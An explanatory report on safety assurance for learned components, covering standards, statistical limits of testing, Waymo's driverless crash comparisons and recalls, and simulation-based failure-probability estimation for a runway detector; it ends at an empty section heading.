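# Safety assurance strategies for AI-based systems: testing, safety envelopes, fail-safe design, white-box analysis and lifecycle assurance

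## What safety assurance is and why learned components make it hard

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers do it for railway signals, aircraft controls, medical devices and cars, mostly under published standards. A system can be safe without assurance, but then nobody has good grounds for relying on it. Since about 2016, a growing body of research has dealt with systems that learn part of their behaviour from data, because the established methods fit them badly.

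Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, define safety assurance as the activities and methods, applied throughout a system's life, whose results support an argument that the system has met its safety requirements. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, define it more briefly as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, adopt a broader definition that also requires the AI's outputs to be ethical, unbiased and fair. The discussion below uses the narrower sense, which concerns harm.

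### The basic terms

A self-driving car may use a neural network that takes camera images and returns a box around each pedestrian. Training adjusted the network's weights, which are its internal numerical parameters, until its boxes matched those that human annotators had drawn on a large set of images. A part like this, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a person, is called a learned component.

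A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For the car, one hazard is travelling at speed towards a person for whom the network has returned no box, even though nobody is hurt yet and the person may step back. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, a book chapter on the general standard for safety-related electronics, describes a hazard as a state in which most of the causes of an accident are already present and one or two more would bring it about. Under that standard, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a car is safe if its remaining risk is low enough for society to accept, so a safe car can still have accidents.

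The detector's errors therefore differ in severity, which a single accuracy figure does not show. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a needless stop is probably less harmful than a collision with a pedestrian the network missed.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as mapped city streets in daylight and light rain, below 50 km/h. Safety claims hold only inside it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish this specified domain from the region where the network actually works. In their example of a traffic sign detector for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may never be learned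 if only a few training images contain it. Poorly chosen training settings can leave further gaps even where the data were adequate. The car has no simple way of detecting that it has entered one of these gaps.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. In the most common textbook form, covariate shift, the probability p(x) of the inputs changes while the relation p(y|x) between an input and its correct label stays the same. For example, when a network trained on daytime images is deployed at night, the brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. Hodge and colleagues also trace distribution shift to faults in the car, such as a blurring camera, and to training sets that lack scenes too dangerous or too expensive to record.

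Evidence about the detector can be black-box or white-box. Black-box evidence comes only from inputs and outputs, such as when testers show the network images and count what it misses. White-box evidence comes from the system's internals, which are the source code in ordinary software and the structure and weights in a network. Ellis and colleagues consider white-box techniques better suited to single components and black-box techniques often better suited to whole systems.

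### How engineers assure conventional software

In the conventional procedure, analysts first list the system's hazards, or dangerous states, then work out how each part could contribute to them and turn the results into safety requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) keeps this step for learned components. It requires the analysis to identify the concrete failure conditions through which the component's output could lead to a hazard, and to state how much risk is acceptable, for instance by comparison with an existing system.

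Designers then divide the system requirements among the parts, and programmers write code to meet them. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, which they call traceability. They often draw the process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side to the code at the bottom, and tests of increasingly large assemblies going up the right. Testers also measure code coverage, the share of statements or branches that their tests have executed. If a branch was never executed, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement called for.

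The rigour required depends on the risk. The general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by "safety integrity level", and Part 5 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) illustrates several numerical and qualitative ways to derive the level from the risk. For a function that works continuously, such as pedestrian detection, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. Silva Neto and colleagues derive from the standard a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour for highly critical continuous functions. That is less than one failure in 100 million hours, which ten thousand cars, each driving two hours a day, would together take nearly 14 years to accumulate.

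Developers do not establish such a figure for software by testing alone, since the hours required are far beyond what most of them could run. They rely mainly on a rigorous development process. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, ties the strictness of that process to the level of the requirement, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains. Nolte and colleagues discuss a Bayesian account of this by Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety, in which a disciplined process gives engineers a strong prior belief that the system is safe and testing then confirms or refutes it. Without that process, the same tests justify much less confidence.

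### Where the pedestrian detector breaks the procedure

The first difficulty is writing a complete specification. A definition of "pedestrian", for example, has to include a person pushing a bicycle and a worker standing waist-deep in a manhole, but exclude a mannequin in a shop window. Any written definition will miss some cases. Silva Neto and colleagues observe that one of the main reasons developers use AI is to implement functions that they cannot specify completely enough to program. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* reviews the software requirements of ISO 26262 and rates the one on specification as only partly applicable to learned components. It proposes adding requirements on the data and checking how well the tests cover the possible inputs.

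The training set then serves as the missing part of the specification, and the annotators' labels define what counts as a pedestrian. Ullrich and colleagues describe how assumptions that engineers used to write down are now implicit in the network's architecture and data. If no training image contains a wheelchair user, a requirement is missing, and no document shows the gap to a reviewer.

Engineers can trace a safety requirement to a learned component, but not to the parts inside it that implement the requirement. They can still derive "detect people in the car's path" from a hazard and assign it to a neural network, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes this link among the things a developer has to demonstrate. But the network's behaviour comes from all its weights together, so a reviewer cannot pick out the ones that implement the requirement. Changes are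 also harder to assess. When a programmer edits a few lines of conventional code, colleagues can work out what depends on them, whereas further training can alter weights throughout a network. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that further training makes all earlier proofs and validation of the network obsolete.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the program that runs the network performs largely the same multiplications and additions for every image. A single photograph of an empty road can execute nearly all of the code, so coverage can approach 100% before the network has processed an image of a pedestrian. Researchers have proposed measuring activity inside the network instead, using criteria such as those in DeepGauge. However, Silva Neto and colleagues report that DeepGauge's developers wanted more criteria before anyone relied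 on it for safety-critical testing.

Accuracy on a set of test images is the more common evidence. Ellis and colleagues warn that relying on it leads to overconfidence, because this assumes that most future data will resemble the data already collected. Networks are also highly nonlinear, and a slight change to an image can change the output a great deal, so a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about similar images.

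Such accuracy is hard to relate to a target failure rate. If the detector processes ten images a second and errs on one in a thousand, it makes 36 errors an hour, more than a billion times the target rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Most of those errors are harmless, since the next image may correct them or nobody may be near the car. A fair comparison therefore requires converting errors per image into dangerous failures of the whole car, and Nolte and colleagues report that research has yet to connect the two kinds of measure satisfactorily.

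Finally, the street or the system can change after release, for example when people start riding electric scooters or the camera's mounting works loose. Hodge and colleagues conclude that, besides evidence of good development, developers need evidence that the system will keep operating safely, which means monitoring it in use.

Nolte and colleagues argue that machine learning is less responsible for the difficulty of safety assurance than the literature tends to suggest. Programmers writing a pedestrian detector with hand-written rules could not foresee every situation on the street either. They attribute a large share of the difficulty to this open world and a smaller set of problems to AI itself, chiefly the opacity of the networks, their sensitivity to small changes of input, and the question of whether a dataset is sufficient. Restricting where a car may drive helps with unpredictable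 situations whatever the software, but it does not make a network's weights easier to understand. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) reports that industrial standards already suggest such restrictions for critical learned functions.

### The 2022 review and its five strategies

Silva Neto and his three co-authors, safety engineers at the University of São Paulo, set out to map everything researchers had proposed for assuring the safety of AI-based systems. They searched five publication databases on 26 August 2022 and found 5,090 references after removing duplicates. They judged 978 of these relevant to AI and safety together, and 329 relevant to the safety assurance of AI-based systems in particular, based on titles, abstracts and keywords. They then read the 329 in full and scored each from 0 to 6 for its quality and its relevance to their question. The 144 that scored 4 or more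 form the core of the review. The scores are the reviewers' judgement, and a high score does not mean that a method works.

The reviewers sorted the research into five strategies, illustrated here with the pedestrian detector. Black-box testing runs the detector on as many scenes as testers can manage, on roads or in simulation. A safety envelope limits it with a simple, non-learned rule, such as braking the car when radar detects an obstacle within stopping distance, whatever the network's output. Fail-safe design brings the car to a safe state when the detector fails or reaches its limits. White-box analysis examines the network's internal structure, and the reviewers pair it with explainable AI, models or methods that show people what an output depended on. Lifecycle assurance adds checks at every stage, from collecting the images to retiring the car, and can combine the other four strategies.

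According to the review, none of the five strategies is sufficient. Exhaustive testing is infeasible at the failure rates that critical systems require. Safety envelopes are difficult to define and can remove the performance advantage that justified using AI. Explanations help an assessor but do not make a system safe by themselves, and many lifecycle proposals list stages without specifying which techniques belong in them.

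The evidence behind the review is weaker than the number of papers suggests. The review excludes preprints and includes nothing after August 2022. The reviewers name nine works that propose a method without a mathematical proof or case study to support it. When researchers did run case studies, often in simulation, the results usually favoured their own method. The reported results can also fall far short of what certification needs. One group tested an unmanned ground vehicle on a 100-metre course with obstacles and found collisions in nearly 1% of scenarios. Another claimed, with 90% confidence, to cover 90% of the safety-critical test cases for automated vehicles, but conceded that its models were not faithful enough for real applications.

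Later surveys fill some of the gaps. Ullrich and colleagues cover standards and regulation. They object that safety research deals mainly with simple AI systems, while developers now build vehicles using combinations of large pre-trained models. They expect no formal proofs of safety for these combinations at this stage. The 2022 review listed distribution shift among the subjects that nobody had explored in depth. Three years later, Hodge and colleagues survey out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, and show where these detectors can help at each stage of development and use. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) addresses the related problem of defining the operational design domain. Its method derives the domain from data, in a form that can also serve as a runtime monitor.

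The five categories overlap, and this report draws the boundaries differently from the review in two places. Silva Neto and colleagues classify the Simplex architecture as fail-safe AI. In that design, a monitor switches control from a capable but unproven controller to a simple proven one. This report groups it with safety envelopes because its safety comes from a limit that the learned component cannot override. The review also classifies network verification as fail-safe AI. Network verification mathematically proves that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. This report treats it as white-box analysis because the proof uses the network's weights. Fail-safe design here therefore covers only getting the system to a safe state after something has gone wrong. For the car, this usually means stopping, which must itself be done safely.

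## Black-box testing: Waymo's driverless miles

The most direct black-box test of a self-driving car is to let it drive and count its failures. This gives a failure rate, the kind of number safety standards set as a target. But when failures are rare, a useful estimate takes an enormous amount of driving.

### How much failure-free driving a target requires

If dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Testers who see none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives an upper limit of λ ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, a thousand hours without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3 per thousand hours.

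The target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour therefore requires about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine. The software would have to stay the same for all of that time, because the calculation assumes a constant failure rate. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need over 50% more driving to meet the same target.

Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general argument about software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, also examined a shortcut in which several teams write separate versions of the same program and engineers multiply the versions' failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much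 testing as the original problem.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program survives another s hours, after t hours without failure, is t/(t + s). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next year, unless the observer has other evidence in its favour. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence, including a good development process, and found none strong enough to support the low failure rates required of aircraft software.

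Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because an estimate that precise requires observing nearly a hundred deaths. Accelerated testing, which concentrates on dangerous situations, is meant to reduce these distances, but Waymo has instead driven a very large number of miles.

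### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 89% of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates themselves.

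Finding a fair crash rate for human drivers is the difficult part of the comparison. Robotaxi operators have had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people leave many crashes unreported, including an estimated 32% of those that cause injury. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with a reported injury, a deployed airbag, or a serious injury or death. It corrects the human injury rate for unreported crashes but lacks a suitable estimate for correcting the other two rates. Leaving them uncorrected probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

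The comparison also depends on whether the unit is a crash or a vehicle in a crash. When two human-driven cars collide, the statistics contain one crash and the mileage of both cars, but when a Waymo car collides with a human-driven car, only the Waymo car's mileage enters Waymo's record. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers even if their risk were the same. Waymo avoids this by counting vehicles in crashes for both itself and human drivers.

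The human data come from the counties where Waymo operates and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. It cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. It counts every crash regardless of fault, including those where another driver rear-ends a Waymo car at a red light.

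Waymo publishes the differences and percentages, from which the approximate counts in this table follow.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, notes that the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data show the same pattern, with 15 such injury crashes against an expected 404. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and many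 of these depend on the driver behind.

### Independent checks

Waymo chose the outcomes, the benchmark and the corrections, so it matters whether others get similar results with a different method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

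The researchers started with 1,692 records from all operators and removed duplicates to get 977 separate incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, leaving 736. They judged 22% of these reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those reportable or possibly reportable incidents over about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

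The two analyses found similar reductions in injury crashes overall, 82% in Waymo's and 81% in the institute's, but they differ more in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 human-driven vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the institute used the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its figure towards the districts it serves. The weighting is reasonable, but it greatly affects the result for the city, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the institute's rates imply 76% fewer. For reportable crashes of every severity, the institute found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco.

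The institute's method has its own weakness, since it depends on the operators' descriptions. Jang used a language model to read the same kind of reports and compared its answers with the coded fields on the forms. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed the automated vehicle striking the other party, apparently because it followed the operator's wording. It also classified 20 of the 112 crashes with a recorded airbag deployment as not reportable, because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by counting every crash with a recorded deployment as reportable.

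Empty cars also complicate the injury figures. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's sample, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes injury. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain the whole result, though they may still explain part of the injury reduction.

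Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than the human average does not make a deployment "safe". The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In other research, Waymo has compared its cars with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Which outcomes the miles can settle

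The reductions in injury and airbag crashes are far too large to be due to chance. The serious-injury result is also fairly robust, although it rests on about three crashes. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to about nine, which would still be some 85% below the expected 58. For some crash types, the evidence is inconclusive. For example, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on collisions with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had about 13, and that difference is not statistically significant.

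The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/n rule, this record only puts the true rate below 0.35 per million miles, while the human benchmark is 0.22. Waymo's cars could therefore have a higher rate than human drivers and still have had no serious-injury crashes there. In Austin, 21 million miles without such a crash give a bound of 0.14 against a benchmark of 0.17, which is just low enough to indicate a lower rate than that of human drivers.

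Waymo does not yet test deaths as a separate outcome because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It reports fatal crashes only together with serious injuries. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths and uses a national average fatality rate that includes freeways and rural roads.

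A closer estimate comes from the institute's sample, in which human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over Waymo's distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would still have a 6% chance of two or fewer. Waymo's record could therefore soon show a difference if its cars are involved in almost no fatal crashes, but measuring the size of that difference will take much longer. Waymo also points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the company's own reconstruction of each crash.

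### New software, new cities and freeways

All these totals combine many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by arguing that smaller samples have less statistical power, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown. The second point is partly true. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so 37% of the total comes from the first half of 2026.

Miles driven by older software versions are evidence about a new version's safety only if the update left the risk much the same. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on setting insurance prices, treats every release as a possible sudden change in risk. Insurers can usually rely on data from past years because human drivers as a population change slowly, but a software update can alter the behaviour of thousands of cars within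 weeks.

A single software release can prove little about rare crashes. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so a release in service for eight weeks would cover about 32 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of serious-injury crashes over that distance would be 0.35. If the update tripled the rate, the expected number would be about one, and there would still be a 35% chance of seeing none. Less serious crashes give a faster warning. The same distance normally brings about 21 crashes with a reported injury, so a doubling would soon be noticeable.

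A new city raises a similar problem, because its streets and traffic may differ from those where the fleet gathered its record. Insurers estimate a city's rate as a weighted average, Z times the city's own rate plus (1 − Z) times the average for all cities, with Z approaching 1 as the city accumulates experience. For four Waymo cities with a combined 116 million miles, Jang calculated values of Z between 0.12 and 0.46, so each estimate relied more on the all-city average than on the city's own record. These weights depend partly on assumptions about how much cities can differ. Jang tightened those assumptions after looser ones gave predictions for new cities that were too wide to be useful.

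Waymo's results in Atlanta are some evidence that its safety record carries over to other cities. By March 2026, after 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency across cities supports the overall conclusion. Teoh and colleagues, however, warn that their results may not apply to future locations or other companies. Most other operators publish little or no mileage data, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rates.

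None of the comparisons covers freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyze separately. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to EVWire, and some of its most persistent problems soon arose on freeways.

### Failures that the crash rate does not show

A car can do something dangerous many times before anyone gets hurt. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, although American law requires traffic to wait because children may be crossing. None of these incidents caused a collision, so none worsened Waymo's crash statistics. Many Waymo cars also stalled and blocked junctions during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, and those statistics don't include a stalled car unless someone hits it.

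Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long contained a function that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After this change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The older function had not caused this error until engineers changed a different part of the system, so the many millions of miles driven before the release were no evidence that the new combination was safe.

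Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, a few days after the wide rollout. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a formal recall in December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault.

The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would fix the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation that covers further incidents in Austin in January 2026.

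In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established whether the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones. A different cause would mean that the first fix worked but was too narrow.

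The flooding recall of May 2026 involved a much older weakness. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo listed 3,791 affected cars and software going back to March 2022. The fleet had driven more than 220 million miles before this event led to a recall, presumably because its cars seldom meet deep water on fast roads. Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, using weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from such roads when flooding was likely.

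In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, and on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a freeway lane closure. Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall report, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the cars may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or failing to recognise the construction zone. Waymo began installing a software fix on 16 June.

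Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall documents cited in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo restricted its freeway operations on 6 November, but its cars entered closed lanes three more times three days later. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall, which covered its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and said there had been no collisions or injuries.

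A second recall filed that day did follow a collision. A car had stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to, and passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight.

These cases are consistent with Waymo's crash statistics, because a fleet can have far fewer injuries than human drivers and still handle school buses or road works badly if these are a small share of its miles. But its average injury rate cannot show that it is safe in any particular rare situation, and the people involved, such as schoolchildren and road workers, may face a much higher risk than the average suggests. Counting rule violations and near misses finds these problems sooner than counting crashes,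 and Waymo's own monitoring found the school-bus fault this way.

Waymo describes its crash data as a check made after deployment, not as proof that the next release is safe. It says it decides whether a release is ready by testing it against acceptance criteria under its safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. This division is sensible because a single release can prove little about rare crashes, but it makes the release decision depend on evidence that outsiders find much harder to check than crash counts. Waymo says every release goes through this process, which would include the one of August 2025, yet the school-bus fault appeared only once the cars were on the road.

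## Black-box testing in simulation: a runway detector

Developers need evidence about a new release before it carries people, and a simulator lets them run black-box tests of dangerous situations without risk. But a reliable system fails as rarely in a faithful simulator as in reality, so the simulator helps only if testers can focus on the conditions that cause failures.

### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any conditions under which the system fails. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in real operation, and failure probability estimation estimates how often the system will fail overall. For a camera system that detects runways, falsification might find that the system misses the runway on an approach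 too steep for any pilot to fly. The most likely failure would occur on an approach much closer to normal, and developers would usually want to fix it first.

Only the third task gives a number to compare with a safety target. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the search may be poor. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies the same framework to ships, still accepts either a failure-free search or a low enough estimated failure probability as grounds for calling a system safe.

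### Random simulation and importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is Monte Carlo simulation. Testers draw conditions at random, with the same frequencies as in operation, and count the failures. If the true probability is p, then n runs produce about np failures, and the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred failures. For p = 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ runs, or more than three years on one computer at one second per run. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that a probability of 10⁻ʳ requires 10ʳ⁺² runs.

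Importance sampling reduces this number by running dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in operation, q(x) the probability with which testers choose them, and f(x) equal 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With n sets of conditions drawn from q, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions. If testers run some condition 500 times more often than it occurs, they see 500 times as many of its failures, but each counts for only 1/500.

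Suppose there is fog on one landing in 1,000, and the detector misses the runway on a tenth of those landings. If testers put half of their 1,000 runs in fog, they will see about 50 failures in fog, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Their estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 10⁻⁴, which matches the true probability that a landing is foggy and the detector misses the runway. Monte Carlo simulation with fog at its natural frequency would need about a million runs to produce the 100 failures needed for a 10% error.

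Suppose the detector also fails on one clear-weather landing in 10,000, which doubles the true rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴. About 95% of the time, the 500 clear runs will contain no failure, and the testers will report half the true rate. Otherwise they will usually see one failure with a weight of about 2 and report roughly ten times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but a single test will give a badly wrong answer either way.

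If testers never test clear weather, the estimate is biased and more runs will not help. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) state in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that q must be above zero wherever a failure can occur to avoid this bias. Testers don't know in advance where that is, so they have to keep running some apparently safe cases, as Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) note in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*. The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur, but finding that distribution requires solving the original problem.

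### How Bayesian Safety Validation tested the detector

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) approached this problem by learning where the failures are while testing. The researchers came from Stanford University and Xwing, a company working on an autonomous cargo aircraft. They tested a neural network that finds the runway's corners in images from a forward-facing camera. The aircraft can then use the corners to estimate its position during an automatic landing. The researchers generated the images in the flight simulator X-Plane and counted a failure whenever the network missed the runway.

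The study varied only two conditions: the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). It assumed that in operation, approach angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that the aircraft needs a detection more often as it gets closer.

The method fits a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run, to the results so far. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which is based on the assumption that similar conditions give similar results. It predicts a probability of failure for every combination of angle and distance, and a measure of uncertainty that is larger far from tested points.

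Each round adds three tests. The first goes where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference for likely conditions that fades over time so that the search eventually covers the whole range. The second goes near the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate it more precisely. The third is a random draw from the predicted failure region, weighted by how likely the conditions are in operation. The method then runs the detector on all three and refits the surrogate.

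Moss and colleagues tested this combination on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 runs. The boundary rule alone gave an error of 94%, because it tends to concentrate on one region and miss the other. Exploration alone gave an error of 4.4%, and all three rules together gave 3.6%, so most of the accuracy came from exploration. The other two rules mainly helped find more failures and more likely ones.

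Testing on the runway detector found 571 failures in 999 runs over 333 rounds. Monte Carlo simulation would have found about six in the same number of runs. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, and it had settled after just over 400 runs.

The researchers calculated this estimate using the surrogate, not directly from the 571 failures. They divided the range of conditions into a grid of 250,000 points, used the surrogate to classify each point as a success or a failure, and added up the operational probabilities of the failure points. An error in the surrogate therefore directly affects the estimate, and a small failure region that no test hit may count as safe. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) likewise treats the surrogate's accuracy in classifying failures as the main requirement.

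On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1% after 999 runs. The true answer for the runway detector is unknown. At this failure rate, about 17,000 Monte Carlo runs would have been enough to check the estimate to within 10%, but Moss and colleagues made that comparison only on simpler problems.

Like the pedestrian detector's errors per image, the figure counts single misses, each at one randomly chosen point of an approach. It does not measure the rate of crashes or of dangerous failures of the whole landing system.

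### What followed

In 2023, Moss and colleagues were using the method alongside conventional software procedures to supplement the certification process for Xwing's aircraft with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A journal version appeared in 2024. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites it together with newer sampling methods from the same Stanford group.

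The newer methods deal with systems that face many more conditions. Two numbers describe a single runway image, but a vehicle in traffic faces new disturbances at every moment. A grid with 500 values per condition would need about 10¹⁶ points for six conditions, and the variance of importance sampling grows roughly exponentially with the number of conditions unless q is well designed. Delecki and colleagues therefore train a neural network to choose each disturbance based on the system's current state. For example, the network learns to make a balancing pendulum fall by pushing it in the direction it already leans. Industry practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already used similar sampling methods but still named the large number of conditions as a key limitation.

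To make a single estimate more trustworthy, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees matter for cases like the clear-weather failure above.

### Searching for likely failures in aircraft and trucks

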